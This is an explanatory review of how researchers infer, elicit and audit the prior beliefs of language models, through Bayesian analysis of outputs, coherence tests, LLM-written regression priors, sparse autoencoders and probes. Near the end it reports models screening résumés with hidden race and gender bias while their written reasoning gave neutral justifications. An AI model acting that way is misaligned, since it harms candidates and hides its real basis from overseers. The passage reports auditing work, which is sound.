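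Probabilities are more informative than choices. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, points out that a continuum of beliefs can lead to the same decisions. For example, a doctor who treats whenever infection is more likely than not will treat at both 51% and 99%. But outsiders often can't get the full probabilities. The service used in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty* returned only the few most probable tokens at each position, so the probability of an answer missing from that list is unknown rather than zero.

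### Random ciphers

Cheng and colleagues try to avoid the problem by choosing prompts that should carry no evidence. In their first experiment, each prompt presented random letters as text encrypted with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model had to name the shift, from 0 to 25. Random letters contain no hidden message, so no shift fits them better than any other.

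Cheng and colleagues tested three small models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 in versions with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. None spread its probability evenly across the shifts. Both Gemma models concentrated theirs on a few shifts, mostly low ones, and the larger Gemma had a dominant peak around a single shift. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Llama's distribution was flatter and put more weight on high shifts.

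The letters carry no evidence about the shift, but the words "Caesar cipher" do, because someone who knows the traditional shift of 3 would reasonably lean towards that answer. The phrase appears in every prompt, so its effect is constant and the calculation assigns all of it to u. Any general tendency to write "3" more often than "23" would also be included in u. As in the trust game, the result depends on the prompt as well as the model.

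The method also closely recovered a known prior over the 26 shifts from artificial data in which the evidence favoured shifts of 12 or 18, whereas a plain average of the outputs did not. However, the procedure was given the correct evidence values, δ, which nobody knows for a real model. The test therefore confirms only that the arithmetic works when δ is known.

### Declining to guess and guessing the stereotype

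The second experiment used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Cheng and colleagues kept only the ambiguous questions, where the text does not settle the answer. For example, one might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them forgot a password. The right response is that there isn't enough information. The researchers sorted the options as fitting the stereotype, going against it, or "unknown". This worked for six of BBQ's nine social dimensions (age, disability, gender identity, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation), and they estimated a separate prior for each model on each dimension.

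BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. A model that never declines to guess and picks the stereotyped answer 60% of the time scores 0.2. A model that declines 80% of the time and picks the stereotyped answer in all other cases also scores 0.2, though most people would regard these as quite different faults.

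The 4-billion-parameter Gemma also had positive scores of similar size for disability and religion, but the recovered priors differed. On disability, the prior gave little probability to "unknown" and a substantial amount to each of the other answers, so the model was mostly guessing when it should have answered "unknown". On religion, most of the probability was on "unknown", and the score came from the remainder, which favored the stereotyped answer. The smallest Gemma often split its probability about evenly between the stereotyped answer and its opposite without giving "unknown" a majority. That split would produce a score near zero and look harmless, although the model was still drawing conclusions about people without any basis.

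These distinctions are useful, but they depend little on the Bayesian method. With δ set to zero, the estimate is little more than the model's average log-ratios, and a simple count of the three kinds of answer would also separate refusals from stereotyped guesses. The average can also mislead. For example, one model might give two answers 50% probability each on every prompt, while another gives one answer 99% on half the prompts and the other answer 99% on the rest. Both have u = 0, but an even prior describes the first model's responses on every prompt and the second's on none. Only the noise variance distinguishes them.

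The recovered distribution mixes beliefs about people with a policy on when to answer, because "unknown" is a response rather than a possible outcome. Someone with no idea who forgot the password should give each person 50% and answer "unknown" every time. Fine-tuning can change the policy without changing the beliefs.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that many questions have no neat categories to sort answers into, and that sorting can hide finer distinctions. They also acknowledge that they tested language models only where they could treat the evidence as constant, and they propose learning the evidence term from a numerical representation of each prompt. That could capture how evidence differs between prompts, but any evidence shared by all the prompts would stay mixed with the prior unless someone measured it separately.

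### Whether there is one prior to find

The method assumes that all the prompts draw on the same u. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that bears on this assumption. They imagine a drug trial with 100 patients that has results for 50. The company asks a language model to make up the other 50 and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. The invented patients contain no new information about the drug. The model's forecast for the next real patient may go up after one invented set and down after another, but averaged over many sets it should stay where it was. Forecasts with this property form a martingale:

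P(next result | data) = average of P(next result | data, invented results)

A Bayesian passes this test automatically, because adding outcomes simulated from her own forecast leaves the forecast unchanged on average. If she starts with all cure rates equally likely and sees 5 cures in 8 patients, her forecast that the next patient will be cured is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 60%. She then simulates the next patient from that forecast. A simulated cure, which occurs 60% of the time, raises the forecast to 7/11, and a simulated failure lowers it to 6/11. The average is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is still 60%.

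If a model's average forecast drifts as it conditions on its own outputs, the forecast has changed without new evidence. De Finetti's theorem shows that if forecasts do not depend on the order of the data, they are equivalent to those of a Bayesian with some prior over an underlying quantity such as the cure rate. Order-independent forecasts always form a martingale, so if a model's average forecast drifts, no single prior over the cure rate can account for all its forecasts.

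Falck and colleagues tested two consequences of the martingale property: the average of the generated values should not change as the sequence gets longer, and later changes should not correlate with earlier values. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and invented patients with a symptom and a disease. After 50 observed coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian for the next 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 further flips. On the bell-curve task, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the martingale property, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient task.

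Falck and colleagues recognise that long sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of straying from the task at each step has a 22% chance of straying within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore rely mainly on the short sequences, where the results are mixed for coins and worse elsewhere. The models they tested are also several generations old.

Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, which drifted over its first few answers and then settled, drifted less if the prompt already contained a few answers drawn independently from the same model. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later probabilities also reduced the drift. Their results on a test of common sense give reason for caution about treating the settled distribution as the model's real belief. The model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when they took its answer from a long run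 of repeated answers, which had settled on stable but worse probabilities. Including five independent answers in the prompt brought it back to 78%.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same logic to step-by-step reasoning by measuring whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which reasoning will move it. If reasoning moves a model's belief from 70% to 85% on average, the belief should have started higher.

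### Coherence in current models

A more recent test uses a different rule of probability. Suppose a model says that a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it isn't. When asked about the claim directly, the model should say 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models such questions in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another. The models had to infer the hidden fact from records in the prompt, for example judging whether a source was careful from its past reports.

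The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. In log-odds, the gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were two to five times as large. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps were stable. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several phrasings would remove much of it. A large part of Gemini's gap remained under every wording. GLM's answers are therefore noisy measurements of a fairly coherent prior, while on some questions no single set of probabilities fits Gemini's answers.

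Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, which makes the test useful to an auditor who doesn't know the right answers.

These results look much better than those of Filbry and colleagues, who found violations in more than half of cases when they asked related questions in separate chats. But Filbry and colleagues used older models and counted violations, while Potash measured their size. Probably more important, they asked about real future events, so the models had to draw on background beliefs from training, whereas Potash supplied the relevant facts. The good results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are therefore better evidence of how well they reason from a shared set of records than of whether their beliefs about the world form a single prior.

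Wording can also change the prior in an orderly way. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models predicted the values of an unknown function from a few observed points. With the points held fixed, a description of the function's general shape changed the predictions much as a prior would, improving them if the description was right and misleading the model if it was wrong. Under a given description, predictions for different locations were consistent with each other, even though each came from a separate query. A model may thus have something like a coherent prior within each context but no single prior across contexts. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) similarly treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. An average over prompts could then describe a view that the model never expresses.

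How much these departures matter depends on their size. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' beliefs are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to become so. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* accepts that the martingale failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's forecasts can still be close to a Bayesian's. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends using Bayesian models for systems that only roughly follow Bayes' rule, partly because it is informative to see where those systems deviate from it.

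*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides the best evidence that a single number can summarize a model's answers about a case well. It covers 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models answered 16 prompts, which included requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. In the most capable models, one inferred degree of belief per case predicted the held-out answers well. In those models, the reply to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the action as a bet. The inferred beliefs are posteriors, since the models had read the evidence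 in each case, and the result does not show that they all come from one prior.

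## Having the model write its prior as numbers

A researcher can ask a model for its prior directly instead of inferring it from thousands of answers. The reply makes the prior explicit only if it consists of numbers, because words are too vague. For example, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites surveys in which some people read "possible" as nearly 0% and others as nearly 50%.

The usual setting is a regression, which predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, from features such as its floor area and age. After the analyst rescales every quantity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the regression is

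price = β₁ · area + β₂ · age + … + noise

Each coefficient β is the change in price, in standard deviations, when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The analyst describes the problem and lists the features, but doesn't show the language model any data. The model returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, which the analyst saves as a machine-readable file. Ordinary statistical software then combines the prior in this file with the data using Bayes' rule.

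If the features are uncorrelated, this works on each coefficient separately. For a written mean m, a written standard deviation τ, and n observations with noise variance σ²,

estimate = w · m + (1 − w) · (estimate from the data alone)

w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.3, the written prior has about the same weight as 11 observations. After 100 observations, its weight falls to 10%.

The regression makes the predictions here, not the language model, so the prior in the file is exactly the one behind them. That prior may still be wrong about the world, and it may differ from the one the language model would use if it made the predictions itself.

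### From LMPriors to AutoElicit

The idea goes back to *LMPriors* (2022), by Choi, Cundy and colleagues. Most learning algorithms ignore the names of the variables, so an algorithm given only columns of numbers may use people's favourite colour to predict their commuting time, while anyone who reads the column headings would suspect a coincidence. They gave the names and descriptions to GPT-3 and used its probabilities as a prior. To select features, they dropped those that GPT-3 rated as unlikely to be relevant. To judge whether x causes y or y causes x, they added the logarithm of the ratio of GPT-3's probabilities for the two statements to a score computed from the data, which is Bayes' rule in log-odds form. They also used GPT-3's ratings of actions to adjust the rewards of a learning agent. They did not ask GPT-3 for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient.

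In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked a language model for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 wordings of the same task, and mixed the resulting 100 bell curves into one prior. Their most persuasive test was detecting urinary tract infections from private records of daily activity in the homes of 78 people with dementia, which the models had not seen in training. With the model's prior, the classifier reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior. Experts could also contribute in plain English. When the prompt mentioned that people with an infection wake more often at night, the prior for the waking coefficient shifted upwards.

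The baseline in these comparisons was a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coefficient, which is easy to outperform when the true coefficients are small.

### How wrong a useful prior can be

Suppose the written mean misses the true coefficient by δ. The expected squared error of the weighted average is

w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

A flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, leaves the estimate from the data alone, with an expected squared error of σ²/n. The written prior does at least as well if the first expression is no larger than the second. Cancelling a factor of w and substituting its formula turns this condition into

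δ² ≤ 2τ² + σ²/n

If δ² is at most 2τ², the written prior wins however much data there is. Otherwise it wins only up to

n* = σ² / (δ² − 2τ²)

Suppose the model writes a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for a coefficient whose true value is 0.2. Then δ = 0.5, and with σ² = 1 the crossover is at 1 / (0.25 − 0.18), or about 14 observations. Until then the prior lowers the expected squared error, even though its mean is off by more than 1.5 of its own standard deviations. Beyond that point it raises the error, but never by more than about 9%.

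Overconfidence does much more harm. If the model had written the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, the crossover would come after about four observations, and at 20 observations the expected squared error would be 3.5 times as large as with no prior.

### An audit against stronger opponents

Zou and Liu (2026) use this arithmetic as the reference in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, their audit of eliciting priors from language models. They suspected that earlier results overstated the benefit. Researchers had often built benchmarks whose true coefficients were close to what an expert would propose, and the standard datasets appear in hundreds of tutorials that a model may have memorised.

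They obtained priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and tested them on 100 random splits of each dataset. They compared these with the best of several classical priors, all centred on zero, most of which adapt their width to the data. The table shows the prediction error with 20 training examples, using Gemini's prior for New York and Claude's for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Written prior | Best classical prior | Change in error |
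|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.011 | 1.074 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.691 | 0.714 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.846 | 0.852 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 2.160 | 1.726 | +25% |

Only the New York result is a clear success. The diabetes gain could be due to chance, although combining both models' answers raised it to a more convincing 2.2%. The gains also fade quickly as examples are added. In New York, the advantage was 2.2% with 50 examples and had disappeared by 100. The bad result on the real California data comes from a few extreme houses. When Zou and Liu counted only test houses within the range of the training data, Claude's prior had the lowest error, 0.686 against 0.705 for the best classical prior. Whether the prior hurts there therefore depends on how much the analyst cares about unusual houses.

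To find out where the benefit comes from, they replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every reply, and Gemini's means were also zero or close to it. This is the right response when the prompt gives no information about the features. When the prompt forbade means of zero, Gemini's numbers depended on the order of the list. The first coefficient was positive in every reply, the second negative in 94% and the third positive in 95%. The signs were right about half the time. Someone who read the file without knowing about the prompt could not have told these numbers from informed ones.

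The New York sales took place between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the end of Gemini's training data, so Gemini can't have memorised them. It could still have learned from that data how size and location usually relate to price, so Zou and Liu also devised three problems whose coefficients appear in no published text, including one on the pressure drop in a pipe. The prompt described the setting and the ranges of the variables but not the formula. Gemini gave the right sign to every feature that mattered and a mean of exactly zero to every feature that did not, but the magnitudes were inaccurate. This is fairly good evidence of some reasoning about the direction of effects, at least for textbook physics and economics.

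Another test gave the New York columns neutral names and wrong descriptions. In all 20 rearrangements, the means the model wrote followed the descriptions more closely than the columns, and one of these priors gave errors 10% higher than the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When Zou and Liu instead kept the real column names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. Names usually outweigh descriptions, so a misleading column name can make the prior worse even when the description is correct.

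### Twenty replies with the same error

Averaging several replies improves a written prior only if the errors differ from one reply to the next. Zou and Liu subtracted the best available estimate of the true coefficients from each reply and correlated the differences. The correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated draws, vendors and paraphrases, though in one detailed breakdown the correlation between vendors was as low as 0.89. The average of 20 replies was no closer to the truth than a single reply.

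Much of the error the models share arises because they tended to write down the effect of each feature on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes a feature's effect with the others held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms cost more largely because they are bigger, so an extra bedroom may add little at a given floor area. On the partly simulated California data, this confusion accounts for about 97% of the squared error in Gemini's means. Giving the model all the correlations between features and asking for effects with the others held fixed made almost no difference on the real California data. A reader could therefore understand every number in the file and still be mistaken about which quantity the numbers describe.

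Shared errors are especially dangerous when an analyst combines replies as if they were independent. The standard way to combine independent reports is to multiply their bell curves, which adds up their precisions (one divided by the variance). K reports with standard deviation s then give a pooled standard deviation of s/√K. Now suppose that each reply's mean is

mₖ = β + b + ηₖ

where β is the true coefficient, b is a bias common to all replies, and ηₖ is independent noise with standard deviation s. As K grows, the noise averages out and the pooled mean approaches β + b. The bias stays, while the pooled standard deviation goes on shrinking. Measured in pooled standard deviations, the distance from the truth is about

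b / (s/√K) = √K · b/s

which grows without limit. With b = 0.5 and s = 0.3, a single reply is typically off by 1.7 standard deviations, so its 95% interval still just includes the truth. Twenty pooled replies are off by 7.5.

Zou and Liu saw this happen with 20 real replies from Gemini. On the diabetes data, the share of coefficients inside the pooled 90% intervals fell from 76% with one reply to 10% with 20. On the partly simulated California data, it fell from 42% to zero.

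It is safer to average the means and set the variance to the average of the variances the model wrote plus the variance between the means. Repetition does not narrow this prior. AutoElicit's mixture has the same property, so its 100 wordings don't create false confidence, but they probably don't add much accuracy either. When Zou and Liu combined 60 replies to 20 paraphrases, the centre was not reliably closer to the truth.

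Asking a second vendor's model for a prior is of limited help because the two models' errors can be highly correlated. On a breast cancer dataset, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.985, yet Claude's prior improved the predictions and Gemini's made them worse. Correlated errors point in the same direction but can differ in size. All these vendor comparisons are between Claude and a small Gemini model, so they don't show how strongly the errors of two frontier models correlate.

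### Deciding how much to trust the file

The standard deviations a model writes are an unreliable guide to how far to trust its means. Claude's 95% intervals contained all ten coefficients on the diabetes data but only four of ten on the breast cancer data, where Gemini's contained one. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found severe overconfidence. According to figures Zou and Liu quote from it, 95% intervals from eleven models contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but additional reasoning did not consistently help.

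One remedy keeps the written means and discards the written widths. The analyst chooses the width that makes the observed data most probable. For uncorrelated features this has a simple solution:

τ² = (average squared gap between the written means and the data's estimates) − σ²/n

or zero if the result is negative. The second term is the gap that sampling noise alone would produce. With 20 observations and σ² = 1, noise accounts for 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.14, then τ² is 0.09 and the width is 0.3. A larger gap widens the prior and reduces its influence.

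The other remedy is to mix the written prior with a vague one, weighting each by how well it predicted the data. If the two start with equal weights and the data are four times as probable under the vague prior, the written prior's weight falls to 20%.

Zou and Liu tested both remedies on a problem with randomly drawn coefficients, where the feature descriptions could only mislead. They compared each prior's log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, with that of the prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Claude's prior as written was 0.095 worse than this baseline. Setting the width from the data cut the gap to 0.023, and the mixture cut it to 0.010. The baseline was hard to match because it was close to ideal for coefficients drawn that way. Compared with a wider baseline, neither remedy did measurable harm.

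This protection reduced accuracy on the three benchmarks where the written prior had helped. The written widths gave errors there 0.5 to 2.5% lower than widths set from the data. The first remedy also leaves the final uncertainty unreliable. With 20 examples, the 90% intervals contained only 33 to 71% of the coefficients.

For a broader test, Zou and Liu fixed a selection rule before looking at any candidates and applied it to public collections of datasets. This gave 18 further problems, all with priors from Gemini. With 20 training examples, the written prior beat the strongest classical prior on six of them, by 1.7 to 7.4%. The difference was small or unclear on eight, and the written prior was worse on the other four, by 9 to 57%.

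The gains were small and the losses occasionally large, which is a good reason to use the remedies. The worst case was a simulated dataset about pollen whose description was unrelated to how its creators generated the numbers. Setting the width from the data reduced the loss there from 57% to 2%, and on an air quality dataset from 17.5% to 4%. A hard rule that either accepted or rejected the written prior accepted the harmful air quality prior every time. At worst it fell 13.9% short of the best policy available, while the mixture was never more than 7.5% short.

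### What the record has to contain

A saved reply is easy to version, but a model's name is not enough to identify the exact model that wrote it. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, collected coefficients written by six models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, for five datasets. They drew 50 replies per combination. They recorded names such as "GPT-5.1" but not the dated snapshot behind each name, and providers can change which model they serve under a name. Nobody can now determine which weights produced the replies, and asking the same model family again would not reproduce them. Langseth and colleagues therefore archived all 60 bundles of replies and call these, not the model names, "the reproducible artefact".

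Readers can use the archive to check their results without access to any model. They trained each regression on one population and tested it on another, for instance training on heart patients from Cleveland and testing on patients from Hungary and Switzerland. They set the overall strength of the prior by cross-validation on the training population. The written priors helped on four of the five datasets, with an average reduction in squared error of up to 7.9%. Control tests with permuted coefficients and flipped signs indicated that the benefit came from the priors' information about particular features. On the fifth dataset, with 27,000 training examples, the prior had no practical effect.

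The study's replies alone are not a complete record of the prior either. The prompts included hints about the expected signs of the main coefficients, so part of each prior came from the researchers. The widths came from the spread of the 50 replies, and for four of the eleven housing features in one dataset, one model returned exactly the same number 50 times. A spread of zero would mean infinite confidence, so the software added 0.00000001 to each variance. This constant became part of the prior: it made the penalty for moving those four coefficients 100 million times the base strength, which in effect fixed them at the values the model wrote. The results barely changed when Langseth and colleagues varied the constant over a wide range, but they had to test it to find that out.

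A usable version of a written prior includes the full prompt, the unedited replies, the model snapshot's identifier, the sampling settings and the code that turned the replies into a distribution. Zou and Liu published their prompts and replies verbatim, and anyone can rerun the analysis offline, but they stored the Claude replies without timestamps or call settings.

A readable file also allows interventions that are impossible with weights. One column in the Boston housing data encodes the share of Black residents through a formula based on a hypothesis about segregation. Langseth and colleagues deleted the column and its coefficient in the prior, which reduced the improvement on that dataset by about a third. But deleting a column does not remove the same association from the remaining coefficients, and comparing the prior with the data won't necessarily expose it. As Zou and Liu point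 out, a prior that is biased in the same direction as the data will pass their trust test.

### Whether the model uses the prior it states

The language model's actual assumptions matter a great deal to someone auditing it, even though they don't matter for the regression. Capstick and colleagues made the most direct comparison between these assumptions and the prior the model states. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo 25 invented rows of feature values with no outcomes and told it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would. They then fitted a line to its predictions to recover the coefficients it was implicitly using, and repeated this over 100 wordings of the task to get an implicit prior.

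The stated and implicit priors did not match. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), they were 0.15 apart for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The implicit priors often clustered around zero and were less informative than the stated ones. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when making predictions. The stated prior could instead be a poor record of what the model knew. Either way, an auditor who relied on the stated prior would have been misled about how GPT-3.5-turbo predicts.

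They also checked whether the implicit prior changed as Bayes' rule requires when the prompt included 25 real examples. It did for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, the predictions were no longer close enough to linear to tell.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, but later models show a similar gap on other tasks. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o accurately described distributions that it failed to sample from, but the prompt already contained those distributions, so this proves little. A test with 100 survey questions is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. When asked directly, in one call, for the distribution of Americans' answers, the model was off by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When it instead played 100 individual respondents,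 one per call, the resulting distribution was off by 0.46.

So the stated distribution was the better guide to the public, but it predicted the model's own behaviour poorly. Fine-tuning seems to be part of the cause. In the open model OLMo-2, the error in drawing from a given distribution rose with each stage of fine-tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) finds the same ordering on nine tasks about human behaviour. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they described it than when they simulated people one at a time, and models that were good at one tended to be good at the other. The main exceptions were models specially trained to imitate people. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at describing, so training can improve a model's simulations without improving its descriptions.

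The numbers a model writes don't always make the best prior. Langseth and colleagues describe LoID, a method that instead infers a prior from the probabilities the model gives to opposing words. It did better than AutoElicit on 11 of 15 datasets. Similarly, a review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that the confidence models put into words is less reliable than the confidence recoverable from their token probabilities, and more likely to be too high.

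The gap may be narrower in the strongest current models, whose stated probabilities predicted their other answers well in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. But that result concerns single probabilities about fully described cases, and a prior over coefficients is harder to report. Filbry and colleagues mention another approach, from 2026, in which researchers ask a model for its prior and its likelihoods over four hypotheses and measure how far its posterior is from their product. Anyone who can query a model can run that check, but it tests only whether the stated numbers are consistent with each other, so a model could pass it and still use a different prior when nobody has asked for one.

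## Reading assumptions from a model's internal activity

GPT-3.5-turbo's stated priors did not match its predictions, and neither showed what happened inside the model between question and answer. Anyone who can run a model on their own computers can record its internal activity, which sometimes reveals an assumption that never appears in the model's output. Outsiders can do this with open models but depend on the developer for closed ones.

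### Activations, directions and features

A transformer represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every input. If a model assumes that someone asking about pensions is old, that assumption has to exist as a pattern in the activations that appears with such questions and affects the advice.

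The simplest kind of pattern is a direction. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and according to the linear representation hypothesis it is roughly a weighted sum of concepts:

activation ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction for one concept, and each β is how strongly that concept is present. If d has length 1 and the other directions are nearly perpendicular to it, we can approximate β by multiplying d and the activation entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum is the activation's projection onto d.

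Single neurons are a poor guide to these concepts, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore search for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Each position in z is a feature, with its own direction. In the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives, training minimises the average of

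‖x − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z and λ sets the price of using features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains what each term prevents. Without the first, the encoder could invent tidy labels that lose the content of the activation. Without the second, it could use many small values on every input.

The penalty also removes weak signals. Suppose an activation has length c and lies along a single feature's direction, and let z be the feature's estimated strength. Minimising (c − z)² + λz gives z = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero, so an assumption with a weak signal could affect the model and still be missing from the list of features.

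Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. They don't need to know in advance what to look for, which is why *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts.

### From a prompt to a tested feature

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model must either identify the state itself or use a memorised shortcut. Their tool, which had 30 million features, is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates what the model's neurons do instead of rebuilding an activation.

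The researchers first recorded which features were active on the prompt, labelled them, and put related ones into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". They then estimated how strongly each group promoted the others. The graph of these influences had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "say a capital" together to "say Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin".

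The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the real model. When they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

A feature's label is still an interpretation, and Lindsey and colleagues call theirs very rough. But they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The swap shows that something in these features affects whether the model answers Austin or Sacramento, though a slightly broader or narrower label than "Texas" might fit equally well. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies a similar test to written reasoning, removing single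 features to check whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that led to its prediction.

Another objection is that the features leave part of the activity unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues represent this part with "error nodes", which show how much is missing but can't be interpreted. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how to measure the effect of this gap by replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and checking how its predictions change. Small changes suggest that the gap matters little for the tested inputs, but a rare assumption might matter only for others.

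"Texas" is a conclusion from the prompt rather than a prior. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) gives an example closer to a default. It reports some features that are active almost only when a model recognises a person or thing, and others almost only when it does not. Strengthening the "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent facts. Other interventions made it refuse questions about entities it did know. So an assumption about the model's own knowledge helps to determine whether it answers. The features came from the pretrained model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. Cheng and colleagues could not separate this kind of answering policy from beliefs about people by looking at answers alone, but researchers could try to do so using features like these.

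### Probes

A probe starts from a property that the researcher has chosen. It takes an activation h and returns the probability that the property holds, usually as

P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A researcher trains a probe by fitting its parameters, w and b, to labelled examples. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to look for Llama-2-Chat-13B's assumptions about the user. After training on 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations per attribute, the probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. This seemed to show that the model forms a detailed picture of the user.

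Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well the users' attributes could be predicted from the text alone, without activations. A classifier given only short runs of text from the conversations scored 92 to 98%, and all the probes' scores were within its margin of error. The synthetic users' lines were written to reveal the attributes. The probes' scores therefore can't establish that the model represents its users, though they don't rule it out.

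Garg suggests reporting a probe's score as a share of the room above such a text-only baseline:

(probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Some well-known findings hold up on this measure. Probes trained on number comparisons to tell whether a statement is true judged 97% of Spanish–English translations correctly. The text-only baseline got 49%, so the probes gained 48 of the 51 percentage points available, or 94%.

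Cases where the user hasn't stated the attribute are the informative ones for studying a model's defaults. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained its probes on users' introductions to study what models infer from stereotyped cues, such as a preference for beer.

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with up to 72% accuracy, but changing the name had no effect on the model's outputs. Probes detected gender-associated wording with over 97% accuracy, and that wording did change the outputs. An auditor who relied on the name probes would have reported an assumption that did not affect the outputs.

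The remedy is to edit the activation and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had models screen real résumés under names that signalled different races and genders. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate kept the decisions nearly even. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Every model that showed a bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications and never revealed the bias.

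Karvonen and Marks computed a direction u for each attribute from the difference between two groups' average activations. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups:

v → v − (v · u − b)u

If the groups average 3 and 1 along u, the edit sets every candidate's value to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the open models, where the researchers could make this edit, the differences fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The directions came from a separate synthetic dataset, so the edit was not tailored to these résumés.

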